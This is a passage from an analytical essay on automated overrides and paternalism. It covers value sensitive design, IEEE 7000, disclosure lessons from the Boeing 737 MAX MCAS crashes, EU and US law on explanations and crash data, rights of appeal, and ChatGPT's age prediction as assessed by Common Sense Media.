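Designers also decide whom to ask and often what to ask about. Friedman, Kahn and Borning offer a table of 13 values to look for, including autonomy, trust and calmness. Courtesy and identity come close to dignity, but dignity itself is not listed, so a wheelchair designer who treated the table as complete might never ask about the talking chair. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche warned that such a list can lead designers to find the values they started with.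 They preferred to let people take photographs of their own lives and explain what mattered in them.

Friedman and colleagues had already called the table a starting point that was "definitely not intended" to be complete. Almost everyone may be an indirect stakeholder, so their rule of thumb is to prioritise people whom the technology affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat. The 2017 survey also asks designers to justify leaving a group out, and to keep their own values separate from those of the project and the stakeholders. The designers of one computer model for planning cities leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to represent economic interests fairly too, so they scheduled regular reviews to check that their own views had not crept in.

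Alan Borning, one of the method's founders, and Michael Muller went further in their 2012 paper, *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*. They called for more modest claims about universal values and a stronger voice for participants. These are improvements, but they depend on designers being honest about what they leave out, since nobody outside the project has to approve the list of stakeholders.

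A company can also consult people thoroughly and then ignore them. Unlike a federal agency writing a rule, a wheelchair maker doesn't have to reply to the people it consults. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) worry that technology may let designers and manufacturers make personal decisions for others without the right or any special competence to do so. They argue that autonomy includes being able to influence transport policy, which is more than being able to answer questions.

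Friedman, Kahn and Borning admit that values may conflict with profit and power, but say the method can still help by producing a workable alternative. Campaigners, staff and politicians can then cite it when a company claims that its design was the only reasonable one. For example, if a headrest speaker could correct a smart wheelchair's user quietly, it would be hard to claim that the chair has to do so in front of everyone in the dining room. But this helps only if someone outside the company learns that the alternative exists.

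### What IEEE 7000 adds

The engineering association IEEE turned many of these ideas into a formal procedure in its 2021 standard, *IEEE 7000*. Sarah Spiekermann, who introduced the term "technology paternalism" with Frank Pallas, helped lead the group that wrote it. A company that follows the standard identifies its stakeholders, gathers the values at stake, ranks them, and turns them into requirements that engineers can design for and test. To find values it might otherwise miss, the company applies several ethical theories to the product, asking about consequences, duties, and the product's effect on people's character. This partly answers Manders-Huits's criticism, although the theories may disagree and the standard has no rule for deciding which should prevail.

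The standard mainly adds a written trail from values to requirements. For the wheelchair, the company might record dignity as a value and then require that bystanders not hear the chair correct its user. Engineers could turn this into a measurable limit on the prompt's volume a metre away. If a later version exceeds the limit, an auditor can trace the change back to the value it harms. The standard also expects senior managers to endorse the ranking of values, so an engineer who defends a costly requirement has their support.

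Companies adopt *IEEE 7000* voluntarily unless a law or a customer requires it. Conformity shows that a company followed the process, but it does not guarantee a fair result. A care home could make the standard a condition of purchase and require the maker to test its powered wheelchair with residents who are not currently allowed to drive one. The maker would still decide how to rank the values, and residents who disagreed would have no vote.

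## What people must be told about an override

People who had no say in an override's design can still object to it later, but only if they know it exists. From May 2017, airlines flew the Boeing 737 MAX with an override that most of its pilots had never heard of. The override played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs how this happened, using interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and Boeing disputes parts of it, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test reports.

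### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings, so engineers mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, thrust from the engines tended to push the nose up further. In one test manoeuvre the control column also became easier to pull, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, requires the force to change smoothly. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

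When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Every MAX had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The pilots could stop it by cutting power to the stabilizer's motor, so MCAS was a soft limit, like others Boeing has favoured. But they had to work out for themselves what was pushing the nose down.

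Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back. The first version for the MAX could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers let MCAS act at those speeds too and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the design. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

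### How it disappeared from the manual

In November 2012 Boeing's engineers proposed a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. The company instead used the existing warning light for speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. Every pilot would have learned from a separate light that the aircraft had something called MCAS. The light would probably not have warned the crews who died, because MCAS activated on their flights, but at the wrong time.

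The next year a group of employees worried that emphasizing the system's novelty could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to use the system's name inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A colleague whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf agreed.

Training mattered because Boeing was promising airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a computer course, without time in a simulator. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. The committee puts the possible cost at nearly $400 million, but that seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without them, the total would be about $280 million. Simulators were also scarce. In January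 2020 Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots. If pilots trained in pairs for two hours and the simulators ran 20 hours a day, training them all would take about five and a half months.

On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official agreed, not knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

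Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says its employees repeatedly named the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information, but an international panel of aviation authorities found that the information reached separate groups at the agency in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do. Boeing also gave Southwest a 75-page presentation in 2014 that included two slides on MCAS, but the airline's pilots' union says its members heard of the system only after the first crash.

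### The ten-second test

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which the stabilizer's motor keeps turning. FAA guidance presumed that they would recognize that fault and deal with it within four seconds. In 2012 Boeing tested this in a simulator. One test pilot, helped by teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", which in certification means a failure likely to kill several people.

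Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as catastrophic, and require specific protections in the design, if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them. Boeing decided that pilots could react in four seconds or less, which helped put an MCAS failure in a milder category that did not require a second sensor. The choice of four seconds was partly a value judgement, because it determined how slowly a pilot could react before the designers had to protect the people on board.

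The difference was large in the aircraft that airlines flew. The stabilizer moved at roughly 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who stopped it after four seconds had about 1.1 degrees to undo, while one who took ten seconds had to undo the full 2.5.

A test with two pilots cannot show how often crews would react slowly, but it was a good reason to test more crews. The simulator sessions also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so real crews would probably do worse. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that the company sent it to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

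### What disclosure could have prevented

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and MCAS had activated more than 20 times.

The same aircraft had landed safely on its previous flight with the same bad sensor, after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer motor. This suggests that a clear warning in the manual could have saved Flight 610, although the earlier crew also had an extra pilot to help. Their captain reported a problem after landing but did not mention using the cut-out switches, so the mechanics and the next crew never learned the most useful clue.

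The aircraft should also have shown an alert that its two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had known since at least August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then the FAA had told airlines to follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure, and Boeing had sent them a message about MCAS. According to Aviation Week, the crew used the cut-out switches, but the force of the air made it hard to move the stabilizer back by hand. They turned the motor on again to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down. Telling pilots about MCAS might have saved the first aircraft, but it was not enough to save the second. Simulator training might have helped the second crew act sooner, before the stabilizer had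 moved so far.

Disclosure to the FAA could have done more, because the agency could have required a second sensor. The international panel thought that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have required a separate review, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. But by then the FAA had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing, so much of the information would have gone to Boeing's own employees.

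The redesign made safety depend less on the pilots' reactions. The FAA (2020) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power to move the stabilizer as separate safety issues. MCAS now switches off unless both sensors agree, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer too far for pilots to control the nose with the column alone, according to the training company Sassofia (2020). The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that airlines also had to install software for the missing alert. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. With these changes, even a crew that had never heard of MCAS would probably survive a false activation.

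### Four things to disclose

In the MCAS case, people lacked four kinds of information:

1. That the override exists, which most pilots did not know.
2. What triggers it, which had changed without the knowledge of the official who approved its removal from the manual.
3. Why the designers chose the rule, including the ten-second result that counted against it.
4. What happened in a given event, such as the Lion Air flight that landed safely.

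The table shows who needs each kind of information, and in how much detail.

| What to disclose | Operator | Regulator | Investigator | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Before using the machine | Before approving it | Before examining a crash | In public documents |
| What triggers it | When it acts, how far it can go and how to stop it | The full logic, and what happens if a sensor fails | The logic of the version involved | Whom it protects, and in what conditions |
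| Why the rule was chosen | A short reason | All the evidence, including bad test results | The assumptions that the event calls into question | How the designers weighed the risk to others |
| What happened in an event | An alert at the time and the record afterwards | Figures for the whole fleet | The complete record | Enough of the record to support a claim |

Passengers on the MAX could have done little with a description of its sensors, so they depended on pilots and regulators who could use it. On the road, third parties can sometimes use the information themselves. If a wheelchair user learns that the American braking tests include only people on foot, she can take more care when crossing and ask the regulator to change the tests. To challenge the rule itself, she also needs to know the reasons for it. Without them, she can show that the rule puts her at risk, but not that the company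 overlooked her or gave her safety too little weight.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring all four disclosures, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to give instructions that cover a system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and means of human oversight. These go to the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, so a woman driving her own car privately would not count. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Providers must also explain their main design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made" (assumptions like Boeing's four seconds), in technical documents kept for the authorities.

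Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that certain other EU safety laws cover.

Cars and aircraft are largely outside these rules even after those dates. Article 2 leaves them to their own safety laws, and the Act only requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. This exemption has a sensible reason, which is that aviation and road regulators already have detailed approval procedures, and a second set could conflict with them. But until the Commission writes the new rules, a driver gains almost nothing from Articles 13 and 14. MCAS would probably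 have fallen outside the Act anyway, because it followed fixed rules written by engineers, which the Act does not generally treat as AI.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them using a high-risk system from the list of sensitive uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a haulage company suspends a driver because an AI camera has repeatedly scored him as drowsy. Monitoring workers is on the list, so he could ask the company what part the camera played and what the main elements of the decision were. If the system had instead stopped the lorry from starting, his claim would be weaker, because nobody at the company would have decided anything. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to be of much use before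 December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system uses AI. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Automatic braking triggered by a shadow hardly counts as a decision about the driver. A lockout that scans a driver's face and leaves her stranded at night comes closer, though a court would have to decide whether the effect was significant enough. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions if a law authorizes them and protects the person's rights, so a government that required such a lockout would have to include safeguards.

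The EU's Data Act is more useful for getting information about a particular event. Since 12 September 2025, it has let the owner or renter of a connected product obtain data that the product generates and the maker can readily retrieve, or have it sent to someone else, such as an independent expert. Joanna Peyrache's Peugeot stopped on the A40 five months before that date, but she might still be able to request any data the company has kept.

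However, the right does not require carmakers to record anything, and it may not cover conclusions that software draws from the data, such as classifying a shadow as an obstacle. A driver who hits the car from behind has no right to its data because he does not own or rent it.

EU law has required a crash recorder in every new car since July 2024. The recorder must capture speed, braking and the state of the car's safety systems, and drivers cannot turn it off. But the data must be anonymous, and the law provides for authorities to obtain them only for accident research and analysis. This protects drivers from routine surveillance, but it also means the record is not designed to help a driver show that the car caused a crash.

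### What American crash records leave out

American law does not generally require cars to have crash recorders, but most new cars have one, and the law regulates those that carmakers install. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and other people normally need consent or a court order to access them. In December 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring these recorders to capture the 20 seconds before a crash instead of five, at ten samples a second instead of two. Compliance is due to begin in September 2027.

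A longer recording will not help if it omits what the automation was doing. On 31 March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported on two crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself and controlling its speed while its driver was supposed to watch the road. One hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The other was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia when it hit two stopped cars, killing the drivers of both. The records show no braking or steering by the Mach-Es or their drivers before impact.

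Investigators had to establish why nothing had intervened in these cases. The board concluded that each scene was probably beyond what the cars' emergency braking could handle. It also found that both Ford drivers had been inattentive and that the Philadelphia driver was also impaired.

The investigators could not rely on a standard record of the automation, because no federal rule requires one. One set of data the Ford car sent from San Antonio ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. Ford's remote data collection system did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so the company could be slow to learn that one had happened.

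This affects the regulator too. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation, but a company cannot report a crash it does not know about. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information, and that NHTSA's data were probably incomplete. A company that collects little data may therefore appear to have a better safety record than one that collects a lot. The board warned that, without a federal requirement, critical information would remain inconsistent and unavailable to police, investigators, regulators and even carmakers. It made new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford.

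A recording requirement would also help carmakers when the automation was not at fault. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy, especially if the record includes video of the driver's face. A rule could limit that loss by keeping the recording in the car, saving it only after a crash or a sudden intervention, and restricting who may access it.

### Evasion, trade secrets and overload

A driver who knows exactly what triggers an override may get around it. In the Ford cars, a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver who knew this could spend most of her time looking at a screen. The NTSB was probably right to publish this weakness. Drivers could discover it by accident, and without the report, careful owners would have kept trusting a monitor that protected them less than they thought. Publication also puts pressure on Ford to fix it.

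The objection is more convincing when a weakness is dangerous and can't be fixed quickly. If someone discovers an easy way to fool an alcohol sensor, the regulator should hear about it immediately, but the public can wait for the details until the manufacturer has fixed it. The manufacturer still has no reason to hide the sensor's existence or its error rates. Similarly, a chatbot company can say which subjects it restricts without publishing the phrases that get past its filter.

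Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Source code for recognizing pedestrians could be very valuable to a rival, but an owner or a pedestrian seldom needs the code. Knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor would have been of little value to a rival, and the emails in the House investigation show people worrying about the cost of training and certification, not about competitors copying the system.

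In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed that part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to show that part to a court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see. The drawback is that she has to trust an official's judgement of evidence she may never see.

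Boeing argued that too much information would overload pilots. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told Congress that the company did not want to put more in the training manual than pilots would find useful. The concern is reasonable, and the crashes offer some support for it. False warnings about speed and altitude helped to confuse the crews, and another message on the screen might have made things worse. But pilots study the manual on the ground, where they have time to learn that one faulty sensor can make the system push the nose down repeatedly, and which switches will stop it.

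A company can decide what to tell operators about an override by asking whether the information would change what they do. When MCAS could move the stabilizer only slightly, in manoeuvres that airline pilots almost never fly, leaving it out of the manual was defensible. Once it could act at low speeds and move the stabilizer four times as far, pilots needed to know about it. In October 2019 Boeing's John Hamilton acknowledged to the committee that pilots wanted more information and said the company would add it to the manuals.

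Carmakers face the same decision more often because they can change an override overnight with a software update. Few owners will read pages of technical notes before driving. If an update makes the car brake earlier for pedestrians, the dashboard could display one sentence explaining the change, with the details available separately.

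## How a person can appeal a single decision

A driver or pilot who learns what an override did may still be unable to get anything changed. Contestability, the ability to get a decision changed, first interested designers of software for professionals. Hirsch and colleagues (2017) were developing a system that evaluated how psychotherapists conducted therapy, and worried that its output might be used as a blunt tool for judging people. They wanted therapists to be able to trace a result to its source, correct mistakes and record their disagreement.

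Marco Almada (2019) extended the idea to anyone subject to a decision made by software. He argued that a representative group of affected people should take part in the design, so that complaining afterwards is not the only safeguard. He called this "contestability by design", which has much in common with value sensitive design.

Australia's proposed AI ethics framework of 2019 made contestability a separate principle. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the responses to the proposal. Most respondents imagined something like an ordinary appeal against an official's decision, with a human reviewer. Academics and companies wrote most of the responses, so they are weaker evidence of what people subject to automated decisions would want.

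*Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes tools that let experts question a machine's output from procedures that let affected people contest it. A driver needs both because she operates the car and is affected by what it does. A pedestrian needs only a procedure for contesting the decision, but seldom has one.

### Explaining, justifying and contesting

Suppose a 34-year-old teacher uses ChatGPT every afternoon to prepare lessons for 13-year-olds, and OpenAI's software concludes that she is probably a child. OpenAI would explain the decision by telling her which signals led to it, such as the time of day and the talk of homework. It would justify the decision by telling her why the rule is a good one, perhaps because it protects many children and adults can easily correct a mistake. She contests the decision when she argues that it is wrong and somebody has to answer her.

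A bad decision can come with an accurate explanation. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a company could word its explanations to discourage appeals. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan discusses software that advises doctors and argues that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability, partly because it keeps professionals engaged with the system.

Contesting a decision also differs from what computer scientists call recourse, which is a list of changes a person could make to get a different result. The teacher might learn that the system would classify her as an adult if she chatted about her mortgage in the mornings. This doesn't help her, because she is already an adult and should not have to behave like a more typical one.

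### What an appeal needs

The Australian responses point to six conditions for a working appeal:

1. Notice: she knows that there has been a decision about her and that she can challenge it.
2. Reasons: she knows enough about the decision to judge whether it is wrong.
3. A channel: she, or someone acting for her, has a clear and affordable way to object.
4. A reviewer with power: whoever hears the objection can change the outcome.
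5. A remedy: the reviewer reverses the decision and, if it did harm, compensates her.
6. An answer in time: the reply comes while it can still help.

An appeal can meet most of these conditions and still leave a bad rule in place. For about four years, Australia used software to compare welfare payments with tax returns and send out demands for supposed debts. The scheme, now known as robo-debt, pressed people to prove they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove they did. Some appealed to a tribunal and won on grounds that applied to many other cases, but the government kept sending the letters, and people who never appealed kept paying debts they may not have owed. The government conceded the system was unlawful only after a class action.

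### Overrides that last a second

Automatic emergency braking may begin about a second before a crash, which leaves no time to give the driver reasons and hear her objection. If the limit is soft, she can cancel the braking, but that is a veto rather than an appeal, because nobody weighs her argument against anyone else's. Any appeal has to come afterwards, when a reviewer could compensate her, clear her of blame if the car behind hit hers, or have the software changed, but could not undo the braking. A reviewer can lift a lasting restriction, however, so even a late appeal against one is worth making.

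Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, looks for an option between tolerating an automated system and switching it off. He calls a system intervenable if it helps people change its behaviour temporarily and then resumes normal operation. He applies this to continuous control, as in a self-parking car, and to decisions on individual cases, such as insurance claims.

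One of Herrmann's examples is a truck's braking assistant. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake even though the driver does not want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off near slip roads and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again. If the presses are recorded and drivers press the button at every slip road, the maker has evidence that the rule itself needs changing. Herrmann calls such a change reconfiguration. The record would connect many small objections to a change in the rule, which robo-debt did not do.

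The button would serve the truck driver better than the person in the joining car, who has no button but bears much of the risk while the assistant is suspended. Herrmann worked out his categories by analysis and did not test them on users, so nobody yet knows whether drivers would press such a button mainly when they should.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

A single wrong estimate of the teacher's age affects how ChatGPT answers many of her later requests. OpenAI announced the age-prediction system in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026). A machine-learning model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how their use changes over time to estimate whether they are under 18. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about as a factor.

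An account judged to be a minor's stays open, but ChatGPT cuts back several kinds of content:

- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could encourage dangerous behaviour
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
- content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming

The January list also included depictions of self-harm. Users cannot turn the content filter off, so an adult mistaken for a minor is restricted until she proves her age. A crime novelist would notice the filter sooner than someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes. OpenAI also stops showing advertisements on the account, but few people will appeal for that reason.

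OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. In terms of the weighing formula, it treats restricting an adult as less bad than leaving a child unprotected, and so sets a low trigger threshold, though it has not said how low. The system also benefits adults, since it followed OpenAI's announcement that they would get some previously restricted content, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*.

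### Getting the restriction lifted

An adult who has been misjudged can prove her age through Persona, an outside company that checks identities for OpenAI. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* calls this an appeals process. Measured against the six conditions, it does fairly well for an adult with a camera and a passport:

| Condition | What OpenAI provides | What is missing |
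|---|---|---|
| Notice | An email and a prompt in ChatGPT when a new prediction moves an adult's account | No similar promise to people placed in the teen version from the start |
| Reasons | A general list of signals | Which signals counted against this user |
| Channel | A check by selfie, identity document or both | A way to verify for accounts that are not eligible |
| Reviewer with power | Persona, whose finding lifts the restriction | A promise that a person will look at unusual cases |
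| Remedy | Full access, and no more age prediction | Anything for the time lost |
| Answer in time | A change that "may take a short time" | A deadline |

The lack of specific reasons matters less here than in most appeals. The teacher's date of birth settles whether she is an adult, so she does not need to know why the software took her for a child, and a human reviewer would add little. Persona's check is close to Almada's suggestion that a trusted third party's software could review automated decisions.

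OpenAI has narrowed access to this appeal since January, when it said people wrongly placed in the teen version would "always" have a fast, simple way to leave it. It still promises this to adults whose accounts were moved by a new prediction. Others have to check whether their account is eligible. In late November, the mobile app was mistakenly showing the option to people who could not use it.

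The teacher also has to give up some privacy to appeal. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an estimate of her age, but she has to trust both companies on this. In return, OpenAI stops predicting her age from her behaviour, so someone who dislikes that more than showing a passport once may be better off appealing.

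A selfie apparently produces a second estimate of the user's age, based on her face, which could be wrong if she is 19 but looks 15. An identity document would correct the mistake, if she has one. An adult who has no document and looks too young can only email her questions and objections, and OpenAI does not say what its staff can do for her.

How well the appeal works also affects where the threshold should be. As an invented example, suppose the restriction does 100 units of harm to an adult who never gets it lifted and five to one who verifies her age at once. If four in five misjudged adults verify, the average harm is 24 units. If leaving a teenager unprotected does 96 units of harm, the threshold under the formula is 24 / (24 + 96), or 20%. Without an appeal, it would be 100 / (100 + 96), or about 51%.

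An easy appeal therefore gives a company a good reason to restrict people on weaker evidence. But the one adult in five who does not verify still suffers the full 100 units, and the lower threshold puts more people in that position. Some of them won't bother to verify, which suggests that the restriction does them little harm. Others have no papers or are afraid to show them, and the average of 24 understates the harm to them.

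### An appeal that cannot reach the rule

Persona determines only the user's age. If OpenAI's software often mistakes teachers for children, each teacher can get her own age corrected, but the next one will have the same problem. OpenAI could learn from successful appeals, as Herrmann wants truck makers to learn from the button. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from the rollout to improve accuracy. It could also publish how many adults the system misjudges and what kinds of users they are, so outsiders could tell whether the mistakes mainly affect a few groups.

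A 17-year-old writing a play about a duel has no appeal, because the software is right about her age and she objects only that the rule is too strict for someone about to turn 18. Mill's defence of liberty applied only to adults, so his objection to paternalism doesn't cover protecting a 13-year-old. This justification for the rule is weaker for a 17-year-old, but testers who compared accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated them.

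### Teenagers the system takes for adults

Those testers worked for the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit. In October 2026 the institute published *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment of the teen version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had relaunched under that name on 18 August. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the relaunch and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

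To test age prediction, they posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They talked about puberty, locker combinations and summer camps, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

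This is a clear missed intervention, but the test is weak evidence of how often such misses happen. The software classifies accounts, so 1,000 prompts on several accounts count as only several trials. If there were five accounts, a system that caught 45% of such users within a week would still miss all five about one time in 20. OpenAI's model also considers patterns over time, and may need more than a week to do so. But a child can come to harm in a week, and a user's statement that she is 13 is better evidence of her age than the time she goes to bed.

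The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated default. The accounts probably had little history, so OpenAI had incomplete information about them, yet they still got the adult version. Either OpenAI relies heavily on the age given at registration, or the default covers fewer accounts than the announcement implied. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to say which accounts are subject to age prediction.

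An appeal is unlikely to correct the error when the software takes a teenager for an adult. The teenager has no reason to complain because she has what she wanted, and her parents may assume from ChatGPT's replies that the protections are on. A parent can get some control by linking their account to hers, but she has to agree and can undo the link at any time. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT, unlike most platforms, has no app-store gate or card check, so age prediction is the first safeguard. She asked what accuracy would be good enough when the error is taking a 13-year-old for an adult, and OpenAI has not published a figure.

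Common Sense Media proposes treating every user as a minor until they prove otherwise. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) calls for OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. Either policy would miss fewer children, but depending on how OpenAI enforced it, hundreds of millions of adults might have to show their face or a passport to keep using ChatGPT as they do now. Nearly all adult users would then lose the privacy that only adults misjudged as minors lose today.

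### Alerts and crisis advice

OpenAI can also alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if the teenager's conversation suggests serious danger. The testers opened more than a dozen new linked accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The wider tests ran for weeks and produced four alerts.

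OpenAI disputes the finding. In a statement printed in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". OpenAI had told Common Sense Media that alerts work only once two accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and some for longer. It has not said how many were in each group, so the objection weakens the finding but does not refute it.

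The institute replied that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That does not fully answer OpenAI's objection, since a feature can be live in general and not yet active on a new pair of accounts. But the objection does not apply to the age test, which did not involve linked parents.

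An alert to a parent, like emergency braking, cannot be undone. One character the testers invented was a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father. An alert might endanger a girl like her more than silence would, and an appeal afterwards would be useless to her, so the review has to come first. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that employees check all flagged content before the company tells a parent, and aim to do so within an hour (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This check gives some protection against false alerts, but it delays the alert when the danger is real.

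The before-and-after tests covered ChatGPT's own advice as well. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, and the testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
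| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, chance could easily explain the fall from 77% to 74%. It is a less likely explanation for the fall in hotlines, but the teen version may not have caused that fall either. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder, though the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. In sexual and romantic role play, it refused every explicit request.

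The OpenAI Foundation pays for part of the institute's work, so it is hard to dismiss the institute as a hostile outsider. Tests like these bring individual missed interventions to someone's attention, as appeals do for false interventions.

### The rules OpenAI publishes

AI companies now publish rules for how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI updated the Model Spec's section on users under 18 for the August launch, and Common Sense Media quotes parts of it. Under these rules, the assistant should not suggest to a young user that it has personal feelings for them or claim to be conscious. It also should not take part in first-person violent role play, even if it isn't graphic, or help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

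These rules follow from OpenAI's stated priorities. When its principles conflict, the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom, according to its *Building towards age prediction*. OpenAI says it aims to let adults use its tools as they wish, within the bounds of safety, but it applies the teenagers' priorities to an adult it mistakes for a teenager until she proves her age. Vaishnavi J welcomed OpenAI's candour about the conflict but thought the company overstated it, because some designs can improve both safety and privacy.

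OpenAI chose that order itself. It says expert advice and research on child development guided the restrictions, and that it consults experts including the American Psychological Association, ConnectSafely and the Global Physicians Network. As with emergency braking, expertise about the harm does not settle how much is worth giving up to prevent it, and none of these groups represents the teacher or the young playwright.

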